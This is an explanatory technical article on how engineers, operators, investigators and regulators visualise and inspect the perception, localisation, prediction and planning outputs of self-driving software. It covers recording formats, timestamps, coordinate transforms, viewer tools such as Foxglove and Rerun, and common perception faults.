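# Visualising the Behaviour of Self-Driving Software: How Engineers and Auditors Inspect Perception, Prediction and Planning

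## What a self-driving system computes, and who needs to see it

Self-driving software, which engineers call the driving stack, turns measurements from a vehicle's cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Along the way it computes many intermediate outputs, such as where the vehicle is, what surrounds it, where those objects may go next and which path to follow. These outputs are numbers in a computer's memory, replaced many times a second, and someone watching the vehicle brake sees only the final result. Behaviour visualisation means drawing those numbers so that people can inspect them. Engineers use the pictures to find faults, and crash investigators and regulators want them for their own reasons.

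### One pedestrian, stage by stage

In this example, a vehicle is travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) along a city street, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 60 metres ahead, facing the road. The vehicle whose software is being inspected is called the ego vehicle. This one runs a modular stack, which is a set of separate programs that pass defined messages to one another. Autoware is a convenient example of such a stack because it is open source and its developers publish the message formats.

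A self-driving system first senses its surroundings. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an overview by the driverless-taxi operator Waymo, lidar measures distance with laser light to capture the three-dimensional shape of the street, cameras capture colour and text, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) describes a full-size vehicle whose lidar produces ten frames a second, each with 115,200 points. In this raw data, the pedestrian is a patch of pixels and a small cluster of points, with no label identifying them as a person.

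Perception turns points and pixels into objects. A detector finds the pedestrian separately in each frame. A tracker then links the detections over time, gives her an identity number and estimates her velocity. The resulting record is called her track. Autoware's *Perception* page lists the contents of the message about each object: its identity, the probability that it exists, possible classes with a probability for each, position and orientation with their uncertainty, velocity, acceleration, and shape. For the person at the kerb, the message might give a probability of 0.95 for existence, 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "unknown".

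The same component also publishes cruder outputs, such as the set of lidar points that belong to obstacles, with no shape or velocity attached. Another is an occupancy grid, a map of small cells that marks a cell as unknown if the sensors cannot reach it, as with the space behind a parked van. Autoware's *Perception component design* includes pedestrians' points in the obstacle set, so a vehicle may stop for a person even if its detector has not classified them as one.

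Localisation estimates the ego vehicle's pose, meaning its position and orientation, largely by matching the current lidar points against a stored map. The sensors measure the pedestrian's position relative to the vehicle, so the stack needs the vehicle's pose to place her on the map. An error of half a metre in that pose can put her in the lane on the map when she is really on the pavement.

Prediction estimates where each tracked object may go next. In Autoware, each predicted path is a series of poses at a fixed time step, with a confidence value. One object can have several paths, so the pedestrian might have one in which she stays where she is, at 0.7, and another in which she crosses, at 0.3. Other stacks predict only one path per object. In simulation, *Lab2Car* (2024) used a prediction module from the developer Motional that gave each road user a single forecast reaching eight seconds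 ahead.

Planning decides what the ego vehicle should do. Autoware's *Planning* page describes outputs of increasing precision. The route is a list of lanes from start to destination; the path is an approximate line of positions with a maximum speed and the limits of the drivable area; the trajectory fixes exact positions, speeds and accelerations. If a pedestrian at the kerb may step out, the trajectory might show the vehicle slowing well before that point. Planning modules also publish "planning factors", short records of why a module stops, slows, shifts or turns the vehicle. A validator checks the trajectory before passing it on.

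Control converts the trajectory into steering and speed commands. Autoware's interface specification, */control/command/control_cmd*, explains that these go out about 33 times a second because the default settings assume a steering delay of 0.24 seconds. A command every 0.03 seconds lets the controller make several corrections while the steering responds. A rate limiter may also alter commands that would change steering or acceleration too abruptly. The vehicle's motion can therefore differ from the recorded plan even when nothing has failed.

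Refresh rates vary by stage and by vehicle. The Autoware figures below come from Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*, which reports them as values observed in 2023, not as requirements.

| Stage | Intermediate output | Autoware, per second | *Lab2Car*, per second | He and Shi, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Lidar points, camera images | – | – | Lidar 10, cameras 42–120 |
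| Perception | Objects and tracks | 10 | 20 | – |
| Localisation | Pose of the ego vehicle | 50 (lidar matching alone: 10) | – | Lidar matching: 7.5 |
| Prediction | Possible paths of others | 10 | 10 | – |
| Planning | Trajectory | 10 | 10 | – |
| Control | Steering and speed commands | 33 | – | – |

A display can refresh quickly and still show old information. On a vehicle running Autoware, He and Shi measured an average delay of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision, including 369 milliseconds for passing messages between programs. At 40 mph, the vehicle travels about nine metres in 522 milliseconds. They cut the average delay to 290 milliseconds by letting programs share memory, though the figures will differ on other vehicles. Anyone reading a display has to distinguish when a sensor measured a pedestrian from when the driving software acted on that measurement.

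If nothing slows it, the ego vehicle reaches the pedestrian in about 3.4 seconds. In that time, at the Autoware rates, the planner produces about 33 trajectories and the controller about 110 commands. Each command changes the vehicle's motion, which changes the next sensor data. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loop as a key reason why the root cause of a failure is hard to find.

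### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with one neural network, trained to go from sensor data to a planned path or to the controls, with few or no hand-defined messages in between. It can use information that those messages discard, such as a pedestrian's glance at the traffic, which has no field in a record of class, box and velocity. But without the messages, engineers and auditors lose the obvious places to inspect the system. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had once worked on a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug", as reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla switched to end-to-end anyway, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that such models are displacing modular stacks as the industry's dominant strategy.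 *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term, since many systems that carry it keep structured representations inside. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such system: training signals run through the entire model, yet it still produces explicit objects and road elements, which help to validate its driving. It is much harder to tell whether a picture drawn from inside an end-to-end network shows what determined the vehicle's path than it is for a modular stack.

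### What counts as behaviour visualisation

Behaviour visualisation means drawing the driving software's intermediate outputs at the place and moment they refer to, alongside the sensor data and the vehicle's motion. Fadaie (2019), in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry*, illustrates the term with three images from Waymo: boxes around the surrounding road users, the paths each might take with their likelihoods, and the trajectory the software selected. In the kerb scene, a developer would see a labelled box around the pedestrian, one line from the box across the road, and the vehicle's planned path, along which it slows down.

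*Engineering Uber's Self-Driving Car Visualization Platform for the Web* (Chen, 2017) describes a viewer (a program that draws a recorded or live drive) that uses two drawing styles. It shows cars, lane markings and signs as realistic models, and classifications, predictions and plans as coded colours and shapes. This division helps people orient themselves, but it can also mislead them, because a realistic car drawn where the detector reported one is as much a computed result as the coloured line in front of it.

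Raw camera footage is an input to the driving software, so it does not show what the software computed. Engineers and auditors still need it beside the boxes that mark detected objects, because a pedestrian the software missed has no box. If the display showed only the software's outputs, the kerb where that pedestrian stood would look empty.

A written explanation generated afterwards differs from an intermediate output, and it can be plausible but wrong. It might say "The vehicle slowed because a pedestrian might cross" when the vehicle actually slowed for a parked van. Autoware's planning factors look similar, but the module that slows the vehicle issues them while it is doing so. Some driving models also produce text as they run. For example, a diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, includes written rationales along with predictions and driving actions. Such text is also an intermediate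 output, but its presence in a log, the time-stamped recording of a drive, does not prove that it influenced the steering.

Passenger screens leave out most of this material. Waymo (2019) described a "simplified view" of what the sensors pick up, with status messages such as "yielding to pedestrians", intended to build riders' trust. Google Design suggests that passengers probably do not want to see everything the car's sensors capture, and the newer screens that Waymo (2026) announced have a Calm Mode that dims them. Leaving out detail is reasonable for passengers because a track that flickers between "pedestrian" and "unknown" would unsettle them, but developers need to notice that flicker.

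### Who looks, and what each wants to know

Suppose the ego vehicle brakes late and hard, stopping a metre short of a pedestrian who has stepped into the road. The developer needs to find out which module failed. The detector may have missed her until the last second, or the tracker may have lost her and then treated her as a new object. The prediction module may have forecast that she would stay on the pavement. Or all of these may have worked and the planner still braked late. The video could look the same in every case, but the drawn outputs of the modules would differ, so the developer can start with the first stage whose output doesn't match what happened on the street. Drew Gray, then chief technology officer of the self-driving developer Voyage, called visual access to sensor data, tracked objects and predicted paths invaluable for sorting such problems. He was quoted in Uber's announcement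 of its own visualisation tools (Uber, 2019), so praise is to be expected.

A test operator needs to know what is happening now. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) describes one racing team's screen, which shows the car's position, its planned trajectory, detected obstacles and the forecast path of another car. A second program plots signals such as steering commands and localisation uncertainty. Video from the track would not reveal that the car's position estimate was deteriorating while the car still held its line.

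Remote assistants have the same question as the operator but start without context. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. They answer requests from vehicles and do not monitor them continuously. Waymo (2024) lists what they can call up, including live exterior cameras, a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and a rewind function. If a vehicle has stopped near a person at the kerb, the cameras show her but not whether the vehicle is waiting for her, for a red light or for a traffic cone it has misclassified. The assistant needs to know the reason to give the right advice. Assistants mainly give advice; according to a 2026 report from Senator Markey's office, which had requested information from seven operators, they generally do not steer or brake.

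A crash investigator needs to know what the system registered and when. Footage can show when the pedestrian became visible to a camera, but the investigator also needs the times of the first detection, the first stable track, the first predicted path that entered the road, the first trajectory that slowed, and the first brake command. Investigators of real crashes have had to work out such sequences. With delays like those on He and Shi's vehicle, half a second passes between sensing and deciding even when every module works properly, and an investigator with only the video could easily mistake that delay for a failure to detect.

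A regulator wants to know whether the vehicle behaves as its maker claims, but video of a good outcome can mislead. Fadaie points out that a vehicle may pass an obstacle test by luck, without detecting the obstacle, and then hit it on the next run, or 2,000 runs later. Video might show the ego vehicle slowing for the parked van and passing the pedestrian with a comfortable margin. If the log contains no track for her and no obstacle points where she stood, the run is not evidence that the vehicle yields to pedestrians.

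## How a drive is recorded, synchronised and drawn

If a display shows no track for the pedestrian at the kerb, the software may never have detected her, the recorder may have failed to store her track, or the viewer may have failed to draw it. To tell these cases apart, an engineer or auditor has to know how a module's output becomes a picture.

### From message to picture

Autoware runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used collection of robotics software. In ROS, a module publishes each message on a named topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives a copy. When perception publishes a message about the pedestrian, both the planner and the recorder receive it.

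The recorder timestamps each message and writes it to a file. One widely used open file format is MCAP, which the robotics software company Foxglove develops. An MCAP file stores the message with a schema, which defines the message's fields, and a channel record, which names the topic. Because the schema is in the file, an investigator can decode the data years later without the vehicle's own software.

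This works only if the schema matches the data. Voxel51, a company that makes tools for image datasets, describes how a valid file can show nothing when played back because the schema has the name of a standard image type but the data uses a different encoding. The engineer who reported the problem ran into it in two conversion scripts, weeks apart.

MCAP groups messages into chunks, and an index lists the earliest and latest recording time in each. When someone moves the time slider, the viewer uses the index to load only the chunks it needs. A message stored outside any chunk has no index entry, so a viewer may never find it.

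Few topics have a message at exactly the chosen instant, so the viewer takes the latest message on each topic up to that instant. It then converts all positions to one coordinate frame and draws lidar points as dots, the pedestrian as a box and the planned trajectory as a line.

Using the latest message works well for a map, which a vehicle may publish only once per drive, but it can mislead viewers about detected objects. According to Foxglove's *Playback*, a manual page for the company's viewer, the display shows a topic's last message even if it is several minutes old. If perception crashed two seconds before the chosen instant, the pedestrian's box would still be on the screen, although a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s would have covered 30 metres. Autoware normally publishes objects ten times a second, so a two-second-old box is a sign of a fault, but the box's age is visible only in the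 message's timestamp, not in the scene.

Rerun, another viewer, applies the same rule to each property of an object separately. Rerun's *Query semantics & partial updates* explains that a program can log just the properties that have changed, and the viewer fills in the rest from earlier data. This saves space, but if an update to the pedestrian's class goes missing, her box shows a current position with an outdated label.

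### Capture, publication and arrival times

Each message about the pedestrian has three associated times. Capture time is when the sensor measured her, publication time is when perception sent the message, and arrival time is when the recorder received it. ROS messages usually carry the capture time in the header stamp field. MCAP stores publication time as "publish time" and arrival time as "log time".

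Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph). At 10.00 seconds, it is 100 metres along the street and its lidar measures the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, at the 130-metre mark. The recorder receives perception's message at 10.10 seconds, by which time the vehicle has moved another 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 metres. A viewer that combines the old measurement with the new vehicle position draws her at 131.5 metres.

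At a steady speed, the picture looks convincing because the error stays the same. When the vehicle brakes, the error shrinks, so a pedestrian standing still appears to slide 1.5 metres towards the vehicle.

Foxglove's *3D panel* explains that the viewer plays messages in order of arrival but places objects by the timestamp inside the message, because a message describes the scene as it was when the sensors measured it. Foxglove recommends arrival time for keeping a display's panels synchronised. But arrival order can mislead about cause and effect, since a short brake command may reach the recorder before the much larger perception message that led to it. Foxglove's *Announcing* describes an option to plot data by publication time or header stamp instead. For a crash timeline, capture time shows when the sensor measured the pedestrian, and publication time shows the earliest the planner could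 have used the detection.

The timestamps need checking. MCAP counts nanoseconds from a starting point that the user chooses, such as 1 January 1970 or the moment the robot booted, so data from two computers may need an offset before it lines up. If the publication time is unavailable, MCAP requires the recorder to use the arrival time instead. Identical publication and arrival times may therefore mean that the publication time was unavailable, not that the message arrived instantly.

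In a live view, Foxglove's log time is when the message reached the viewer, so it includes any network delay. *Playback*, from the manual for the related viewer Lichtblick, lists buffering and batch processing as further causes of timing discrepancies.

### Coordinate transforms and calibration

Chen says one of the biggest challenges in building Uber's viewer was that the data mixed coordinate systems. Some of it was in latitude and longitude, some on a grid in metres, and some relative to the vehicle.

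Viewers reconcile these systems with transforms. A transform is a shift and a rotation that convert positions from one coordinate frame to another. In Foxglove's *FrameTransform* format, each transform has a timestamp, the names of the two frames, the shift and the rotation. Lichtblick's *Frame Transforms* gives an example of a chain, which leads from the world to the centre of the vehicle, then to its rear axle and then to the sensor's mounting point. To place a lidar point on the map, the viewer works through the chain in the opposite direction:

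position relative to sensor → position relative to vehicle → position on map

Calibration provides the conversion from sensor coordinates to vehicle coordinates, which stays fixed unless something moves the sensor, while localisation provides the conversion from vehicle coordinates to map coordinates, which changes as the vehicle drives.

Suppose the lidar sits 1.5 metres in front of the rear axle and measures the pedestrian 28.5 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. She is then 30 metres ahead of the rear axle and 3 metres to its right. If the rear axle is at map position (100, 50) and the vehicle's heading is θ, measured anticlockwise from the map's x-axis, her position is:

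x = 100 + 30 cos θ + 3 sin θ

y = 50 + 30 sin θ − 3 cos θ

With a heading of 0°, this gives (130, 47). If the localised heading is wrongly 1°, the result is about (130.05, 47.52), which puts her half a metre closer to the vehicle's lane.

Foxglove's 3D panel can place an object only if it has a complete set of transforms from the object's frame to the display's frame, available at or before the object's timestamp. If a transform is missing, the log may contain a correct track for a pedestrian while the scene shows an empty kerb.

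Unlike a timing error, a calibration error remains when the vehicle stops. If the mounting angle is wrong by one degree, objects shift sideways by about 17 centimetres at 10 metres and about a metre at 60 metres. On the camera image, boxes from the lidar fit nearby people fairly well but sit to one side of distant ones. If the vehicle has two lidars and one is miscalibrated, a single wall can appear as two lines at a slight angle to each other.

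An auditor then has to find out whether the vehicle used the same wrong values. If it did, the planner also received the wrong position for the pedestrian. If only the viewer loaded them, the vehicle may have located her correctly. MCAP files can hold calibration data as an attachment, so the auditor can compare the vehicle's values with the viewer's.

Foxglove can project a camera image onto the ground, which lines up lane markings with the rest of the scene but distorts anything upright, including pedestrians.

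### From desktop programs to browser links

RViz, the long-standing viewer for ROS, is a desktop program that draws messages as they arrive. To review a recorded drive, an engineer plays the file with rosbag, which republishes the stored messages. According to the ROS documentation, rosbag acts like any other ROS program, so recorded data can stand in for live data. Plots, camera images and text logs have separate programs. The 2023 ROSCon talk *What is Robotics Observability* describes such tools as suited to prototypes, with limited support for different operating systems and no cloud-based workflows.

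At self-driving companies, people in several places needed to look at the same incident. Chen explains that Uber chose the browser in 2017 because anyone could use the viewer on any operating system, new features arrived when the user refreshed the page, and users could report an incident with a single link. Foxglove later added a similar feature that lets users trim a recording to a few seconds and copy a link to that selection. A colleague who opens the link doesn't have to install ROS or search for the file.

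Dreamview, the viewer for Baidu's open-source Apollo stack, is more closely tied to one driving stack than the other browser viewers described here. According to Apollo's *Dreamview Usage Table*, operators can use it to switch modules on and off and to start the car driving. It also has ready-made symbols for Apollo's outputs, such as a "fence" at each planned stop, with an icon showing the reason. Operators can read these without designing a display, but the symbols are little use to a team whose stack produces different outputs.

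Uber's AVS (Autonomous Visualization System) separates the data from the drawing. A data format called XVIZ describes a scene as streams of basic elements such as points, object boundaries and trajectories, and a set of components called streetscape.gl draws those streams in a browser. A team can change its driving stack without rewriting the viewer as long as it converts the outputs to XVIZ, but this conversion adds a step in which the data can change.

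Webviz, from the driverless-taxi company Cruise, reads ROS recordings directly. According to the launch announcement, *Webviz*, users could drag a file into the browser, which processed the data without sending it to a server. Webviz combined the functions of RViz and several companion programs in one window, as panels that users could arrange and share. Cruise used it for road and simulated drives, and investigators later used its displays as evidence about a crash.

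Foxglove's viewer began as a fork of Webviz, a separate version that started from the same code. According to Foxglove, many of its staff had worked at Cruise. The viewer, then called Foxglove Studio, was open source until Macneil (2024) announced a change of strategy in *Foxglove 2.0*. In the forum discussion of the announcement, Macneil wrote that the company could not sustain full-time development while giving its main product away. A user there worried about losing the desktop version because their team often worked without an internet connection. Foxglove kept it, so the move to browsers has not been complete.

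In *Foxglove vs. Foxglove Studio*, Banisadr (2026) counts more than 50 closed-source releases since then and warns that teams maintaining forks of the old version can fall 6 to 18 months behind. The warning comes from a company selling the alternative, but forks do need maintenance as browsers and video formats change. Lichtblick is one such fork, for automotive and robotics engineers, and its code was still changing in June 2026.

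In Rerun, a user can switch between several timelines, such as the camera's frame number and the time of logging, which makes mismatches between them easier to notice.

| Tool | Design | Licence | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RViz | Desktop viewer for ROS messages | Open source | Comes with ROS |
| Dreamview | Browser viewer and controls for Apollo | Open source | Comes with Apollo |
| AVS | XVIZ data format and browser components | Open source | Original developer no longer backs it |
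| Webviz | Browser panels for ROS recordings | Open source | Original developer no longer backs it |
| Foxglove | Browser and desktop panels for many formats | Closed source, with free and paid plans; versions up to 1.87.0 use the Mozilla Public License 2.0 | New releases, including 3.4.2 in October |
| MCAP | File format for recordings | Apache 2.0 | Active development |
| Lichtblick | Fork of Foxglove Studio | Mozilla Public License 2.0 for most functions | Lichtblick's main code updated in June |
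| Rerun | Desktop and browser viewer with its own data model | MIT for the viewer and logging tools; Rerun Hub, its large-scale storage service, is commercial | Active development |

Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2021, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Anyone can still use the AVS or Webviz code, but a team that adopts either will probably have to fix bugs itself.

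Foxglove's licence change harmed existing recordings less than it might have, because MCAP remained a separate open project and both Lichtblick and Rerun can open MCAP files. An open-source viewer also helps auditors, because anyone can read the code that produced a picture and keep a copy of that exact version.

### What a viewer can add or hide

Autoware publishes objects about ten times a second, while a typical screen refreshes 60 times. A viewer can hold each box still for six screen frames, or it can interpolate by calculating positions in between. Interpolation makes movement look natural, but the driving software never computed most of the positions shown. Smoothing also changes the positions the software did compute. If the tracker loses the pedestrian and picks her up again 60 centimetres away, the jump is evidence of a fault, but smoothing could make it look like an ordinary step.

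Data can also change before it reaches the viewer. *Vehicle-road Cooperative Simulation and 3D Visualization System* (Wu, 2022) describes a display built on AVS for simulated vehicles and roadside sensors. Before converting the data to XVIZ, Wu's program removed missing items, added missing values or filtered out noise. That is reasonable for a research demonstration, but in an investigation the "noise" might be the flickering detection that explains why the vehicle braked late. Investigators also couldn't tell an added value from a measured one unless the program had marked it.

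Some settings hide data by design. Foxglove's custom colour mode for occupancy grids, which covers cell values from 0 to 100, makes cells with a value of exactly 100 fully transparent. ROS grids normally use 100 for a cell that is certainly occupied, so the most certain obstacles could vanish from the picture.

Other settings create shapes that did not exist at any one moment. Drawing the last ten lidar frames together makes walls and kerbs easier to see because they have more points, but a walking pedestrian leaves a trail that can look like a small group of people.

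Viewers also have bugs. Foxglove's release notes list several that the company fixed in 2.45 to 2.48:

- Objects drawn over a video could appear ahead of the video frame behind them.
- Laser points disappeared from the 3D scene when the user turned on a particular depth setting.
- A panel that shows changes of state over time did not show gaps where a value was missing.
- Text messages from one type of log all appeared as low-priority "debug" messages, whatever their real severity.

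An investigator could have mistaken any of these bugs for a fault in the vehicle, or missed a real fault because of them. An investigation report should therefore state which version of the viewer produced each image. Foxglove's long list of published bug fixes does not mean it is less reliable than a viewer that publishes none.

Live views can lose data too. Foxglove drops messages larger than 256 MB from a live connection and issues a warning. When Rerun reaches its memory limit, it discards the oldest data, so the beginning of a long drive disappears from the display. In both cases, a separate recording on the vehicle may still be complete.

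A message that never reached the recording is a more serious loss. MCAP has an optional message counter that can help find gaps. If message 4,019 follows message 4,017, one is missing. But a recorder may leave the counter at zero. It may also number the messages itself as they arrive, so a message lost on the way to the recorder leaves no gap in the numbering.

An engineer who sees an empty kerb where a pedestrian should be should read the raw messages for that moment before blaming perception. If the messages include a track for the pedestrian, the problem is in the drawing, and opening the same file in a second viewer can help confirm this. If they don't, the engineer has to check whether messages were lost and what the recorder was set to store.

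### How much to record

Recording everything takes a lot of space. The lidar on He and Shi's vehicle produces about 1.15 million points a second, or roughly 66 GB an hour at 16 bytes a point. Uncompressed colour video from one camera, at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second, would add about 670 GB an hour. A list of 50 detected objects at 500 bytes each, published ten times a second, needs less than 1 GB an hour.

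Keeping only the objects would save most of that space, but it would also discard the evidence of any pedestrian whom perception missed.

Foxglove's *Logging strategies* suggests a compromise: record lightweight data all the time, and switch to detailed recording when the system detects a problem. But if the software never detects a pedestrian, detailed recording may not start until the vehicle brakes hard or hits her, after the most important seconds have passed. A recorder can reduce this risk by holding the last minute of detailed data in memory and saving it when detailed recording starts. Recorders required by law generally store much less than a developer's log.

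File handling also affects which data is kept. Foxglove's *Best practices for recording and uploading robotics data* recommends short files, commonly of one minute each, because a 1 GB file is easier to upload than a 500 GB one. It also suggests storing sensor data separately from lightweight data and deleting unimportant files as the disk fills up. Someone has to decide which files are unimportant, often before anyone knows that an incident will need investigating. Short files can also lack data that the viewer needs. If the vehicle published its map only at the start of the drive, a file from the twentieth minute may not contain it, and the viewer will draw the pedestrian on a blank background.

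Compression saves space without deleting whole files. MCAP can compress its chunks without losing data, but common video formats discard fine detail. The loss rarely matters to a person watching the footage, but it can matter when engineers re-run perception on the recording, because the detector then receives slightly different pixels from those it processed on the road.

Some results never reach a recorder because the module does not publish them. A detector might give the pedestrian a score of 0.4 and discard the detection because its threshold is 0.5. Unless the developers had set the detector to publish rejected candidates too, the log would look the same as if it had found no candidate.

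## Showing what the vehicle detected and where it thought it was

A display of what the vehicle detected can mislead even when the log is complete and the viewer has no bugs, because each standard display leaves out part of what the software computed. Localisation displays have the same weakness, and an error in the vehicle's estimated position can look just like an error in a pedestrian's detected position.

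### What the standard displays leave out

A point cloud is the display closest to the raw measurements. Each dot marks a place where a laser pulse hit something, and viewing software usually colours the dots by height or strength of reflection. The dots have no labels, and few of them fall on distant objects. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring dots are 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so each row puts two or three dots on a person half a metre wide. An area without dots may be empty, or a van may be blocking the laser. According to Chen, Uber's viewer used point clouds for objects that had not yet been classified, so dots between the labelled boxes could still represent obstacles.

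A 3D box summarises the estimate for one object. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that compute an object's centre, size, heading and velocity, with an uncertainty for each except velocity. If a viewer draws only the outline, the box's edges look equally sharp whether its position is accurate to ten centimetres or to a metre. Boxes also simplify shape, as the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes, so a van's open door may stick out of its box. Realistic models add detail that nobody measured. For example, Autoware's viewer plugin can draw each car as a saloon or an SUV, but it chooses by the ratio of the box's height to its length.

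The viewer draws a box on a camera image by projecting the box's corners using the camera's calibration. This overlay is the quickest way to check that there is a person inside the box, but it hides errors in distance because a box twice as far away and twice as large covers the same pixels. Engineers therefore need the view from above as well.

Labels and arrows leave out more detail. A class label usually gives only the top-scoring class, so an object scored 0.51 for "pedestrian" and 0.49 for "cyclist" looks the same as one scored 0.99 for "pedestrian". A velocity arrow shows an estimate based on several frames, so it may be unreliable for a newly detected object. A track's identity number shows which boxes the software has linked across frames, but those boxes may not all show the same person.

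Boxes suit compact objects of a known class. An occupancy grid can cover everything else by dividing space into cells, called voxels when the grid is three-dimensional. The software in *SUG-Occ* (2026) uses camera images to predict a category for every voxel, including free space. *Semantic Occupancy Prediction with Dual Range-Voxel Representation* (2026) contrasts such grids with detectors, which focus on foreground objects, and with labelled lidar points, which cover only scattered spots.

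A basic grid of this kind doesn't record objects' identities or velocities, so two pedestrians close together can merge into one block. The grid also contains guesses. *VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that camera-based methods predict hidden regions as well as visible ones, and that the evidence may be especially unreliable near object edges. On screen, a predicted voxel behind a parked van looks the same as one in full view.

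The meaning of "free" varies too. *Mapping LiDAR and Camera Measurements in a Dual Top-View Grid Representation* (2022) treats a cell as free only if the whole height the vehicle needs is clear. *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) divides the evidence for each voxel between occupied, free and uncertain. A viewer that draws only the occupied cells leaves both free and uncertain ones blank, so the unseen space behind a van looks as safe as an empty road.

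### Five perception faults

Sometimes the camera image shows a pedestrian but the software has drawn no box around her. If the lidar point cloud has dots where she stands, the lidar measured her and the detector missed her. If it has none, something may have blocked the laser. Distant objects are much easier to miss. *er.autopilot 1.0* compares a racing team's detections with a rival car's satellite position. The team's software found the car every time within 50 metres but missed it in 327 of 925 cases between 100 and 150 metres. Detectors can also miss objects in unfamiliar conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which a detector was trained on one collection of street images and tested on another, and most of its errors were missed objects.

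A **false object** is a box that appears where the camera and the point cloud show nothing. Steam, a reflection or the tracker can cause one. Many trackers keep a box for a few frames after the detector loses an object, moving it to the object's predicted position. *Albireo* (2026), which does this for video on small computers, allows two missed frames in a row by default. In trials with limits of five or eight frames, accuracy fell because outdated boxes stayed on the screen. Before calling a box false, an engineer should check whether the object is real but hidden from the camera.

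With a **flickering class**, the box stays in place while its label alternates, for example between "pedestrian" and "unknown". Prediction often depends on class, so the forecast path may change whenever the label does, as it did before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. This fault is easy to overlook in Autoware's plugin, which draws all classes in one colour unless the user turns on separate colours.

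**Switched identity.** Two pedestrians pass each other and their tracking numbers swap, or one pedestrian disappears behind a van and comes out with a new number. These errors come from how trackers link boxes between frames. *Pylot* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple tracker that predicts each object's next position, assuming constant velocity, and pairs the predictions with the new boxes. It is fast but performs poorly when objects hide one another. A second tracker also compares the objects' appearance, which helps but takes longer.

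Models make identity switches even when the boxes are correct. *Mask What Matters* (2026) gave five models the correct boxes for a large set of driving videos, so the models only had to link the boxes over time. Each made between 9,018 and 10,550 identity switches. Better matching helps. A method in *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) made 31.3% fewer switches than an earlier one, without using appearance.

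**A box can be misplaced or the wrong size.** It may sit to one side of its lidar dots, or be so wide that it reaches into the next lane. If the error varies from frame to frame, the box shakes, and later modules can register the shaking as motion. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows a stationary vehicle whose shaking box led to a forecast that it was about to merge into traffic.

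Engineers comparing two positions need to know which part of the object each one describes, because a mismatch can look like a detection error. In the racing team's test, detections 10 to 25 metres away were off by an average of 3.4 metres along the direction of travel. But the satellite position referred to the front of the rival car, which was almost five metres long, while the detector usually marked the back.

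### Why a time strip shows more than a frame

A time strip plots a track's properties along a time axis, as in this made-up second from the recording of a pedestrian walking towards the kerb at 1.4 m/s:

| Time (s) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | ped. | ped. | unknown | ped. | ped. | – | – | ped. | ped. | ped. |
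| Track | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | – | – | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Speed (m/s) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | – | – | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Someone who pauses the scene at 0.1 or 0.9 seconds sees a correctly labelled box in the right place. The strip shows that the label changed and that the pedestrian's box disappeared for two frames, then came back as a different track. The new track started with a speed of zero, so at 0.7 seconds the prediction module could have forecast that the pedestrian would stand still.

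*Albireo* describes how one weak detection can remove a visible person from the output for several frames. Blur, a change of light or partial cover pushes the detector's score below its threshold for one frame, and the tracker deletes the track. When the detector finds the person again, the tracker starts a tentative track, which may need several more detections before the tracker publishes it.

Teams can also summarise the strip as a number. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition at night, defines the flip rate as the share of consecutive pairs of observations in a track whose labels differ. Track 17 has four such pairs, and the label changes in two of them, so its flip rate is 50%. The rate is calculated within each track, so it does not count the change from track 17 to track 23. It also does not measure correctness, because a system that always gives the same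 wrong label has a flip rate of zero.

The same study reduced flicker by locking a label once it had appeared in at least three of the last five observations with high enough confidence. This cut the flip rate from 2.23% to 0.69% and improved accuracy. However, a locked label can outlast the evidence for it, and a smooth strip may reflect only the lock. Wang and colleagues similarly note that trackers hide instability in the detector by design. It therefore helps to plot the detector's output on its own row above the tracker's.

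Standard accuracy tests do not replace this kind of inspection. Wang and colleagues scored detectors on how steady their confidence and their estimates of each object's position, size and heading stayed between frames, and found no evident correlation between steadiness and the usual accuracy scores. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, three sign-recognition systems lost 20 to 30 percentage points of detection accuracy when the researchers switched from selected still images to complete videos from the same drives.

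Occupancy grids flicker too. They have no tracks to plot, so *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) measures changes in voxels between frames, separately for moving and stationary objects. A wall whose voxels appear and disappear is easy to spot in a plot of these changes, because a wall should stay the same.

### Confidence scores and display thresholds

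Viewers often print a score beside each box. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the object is real only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 detections scored 0.9 are correct. This also applies to the class score in Autoware (2026), although its field is named "probability".

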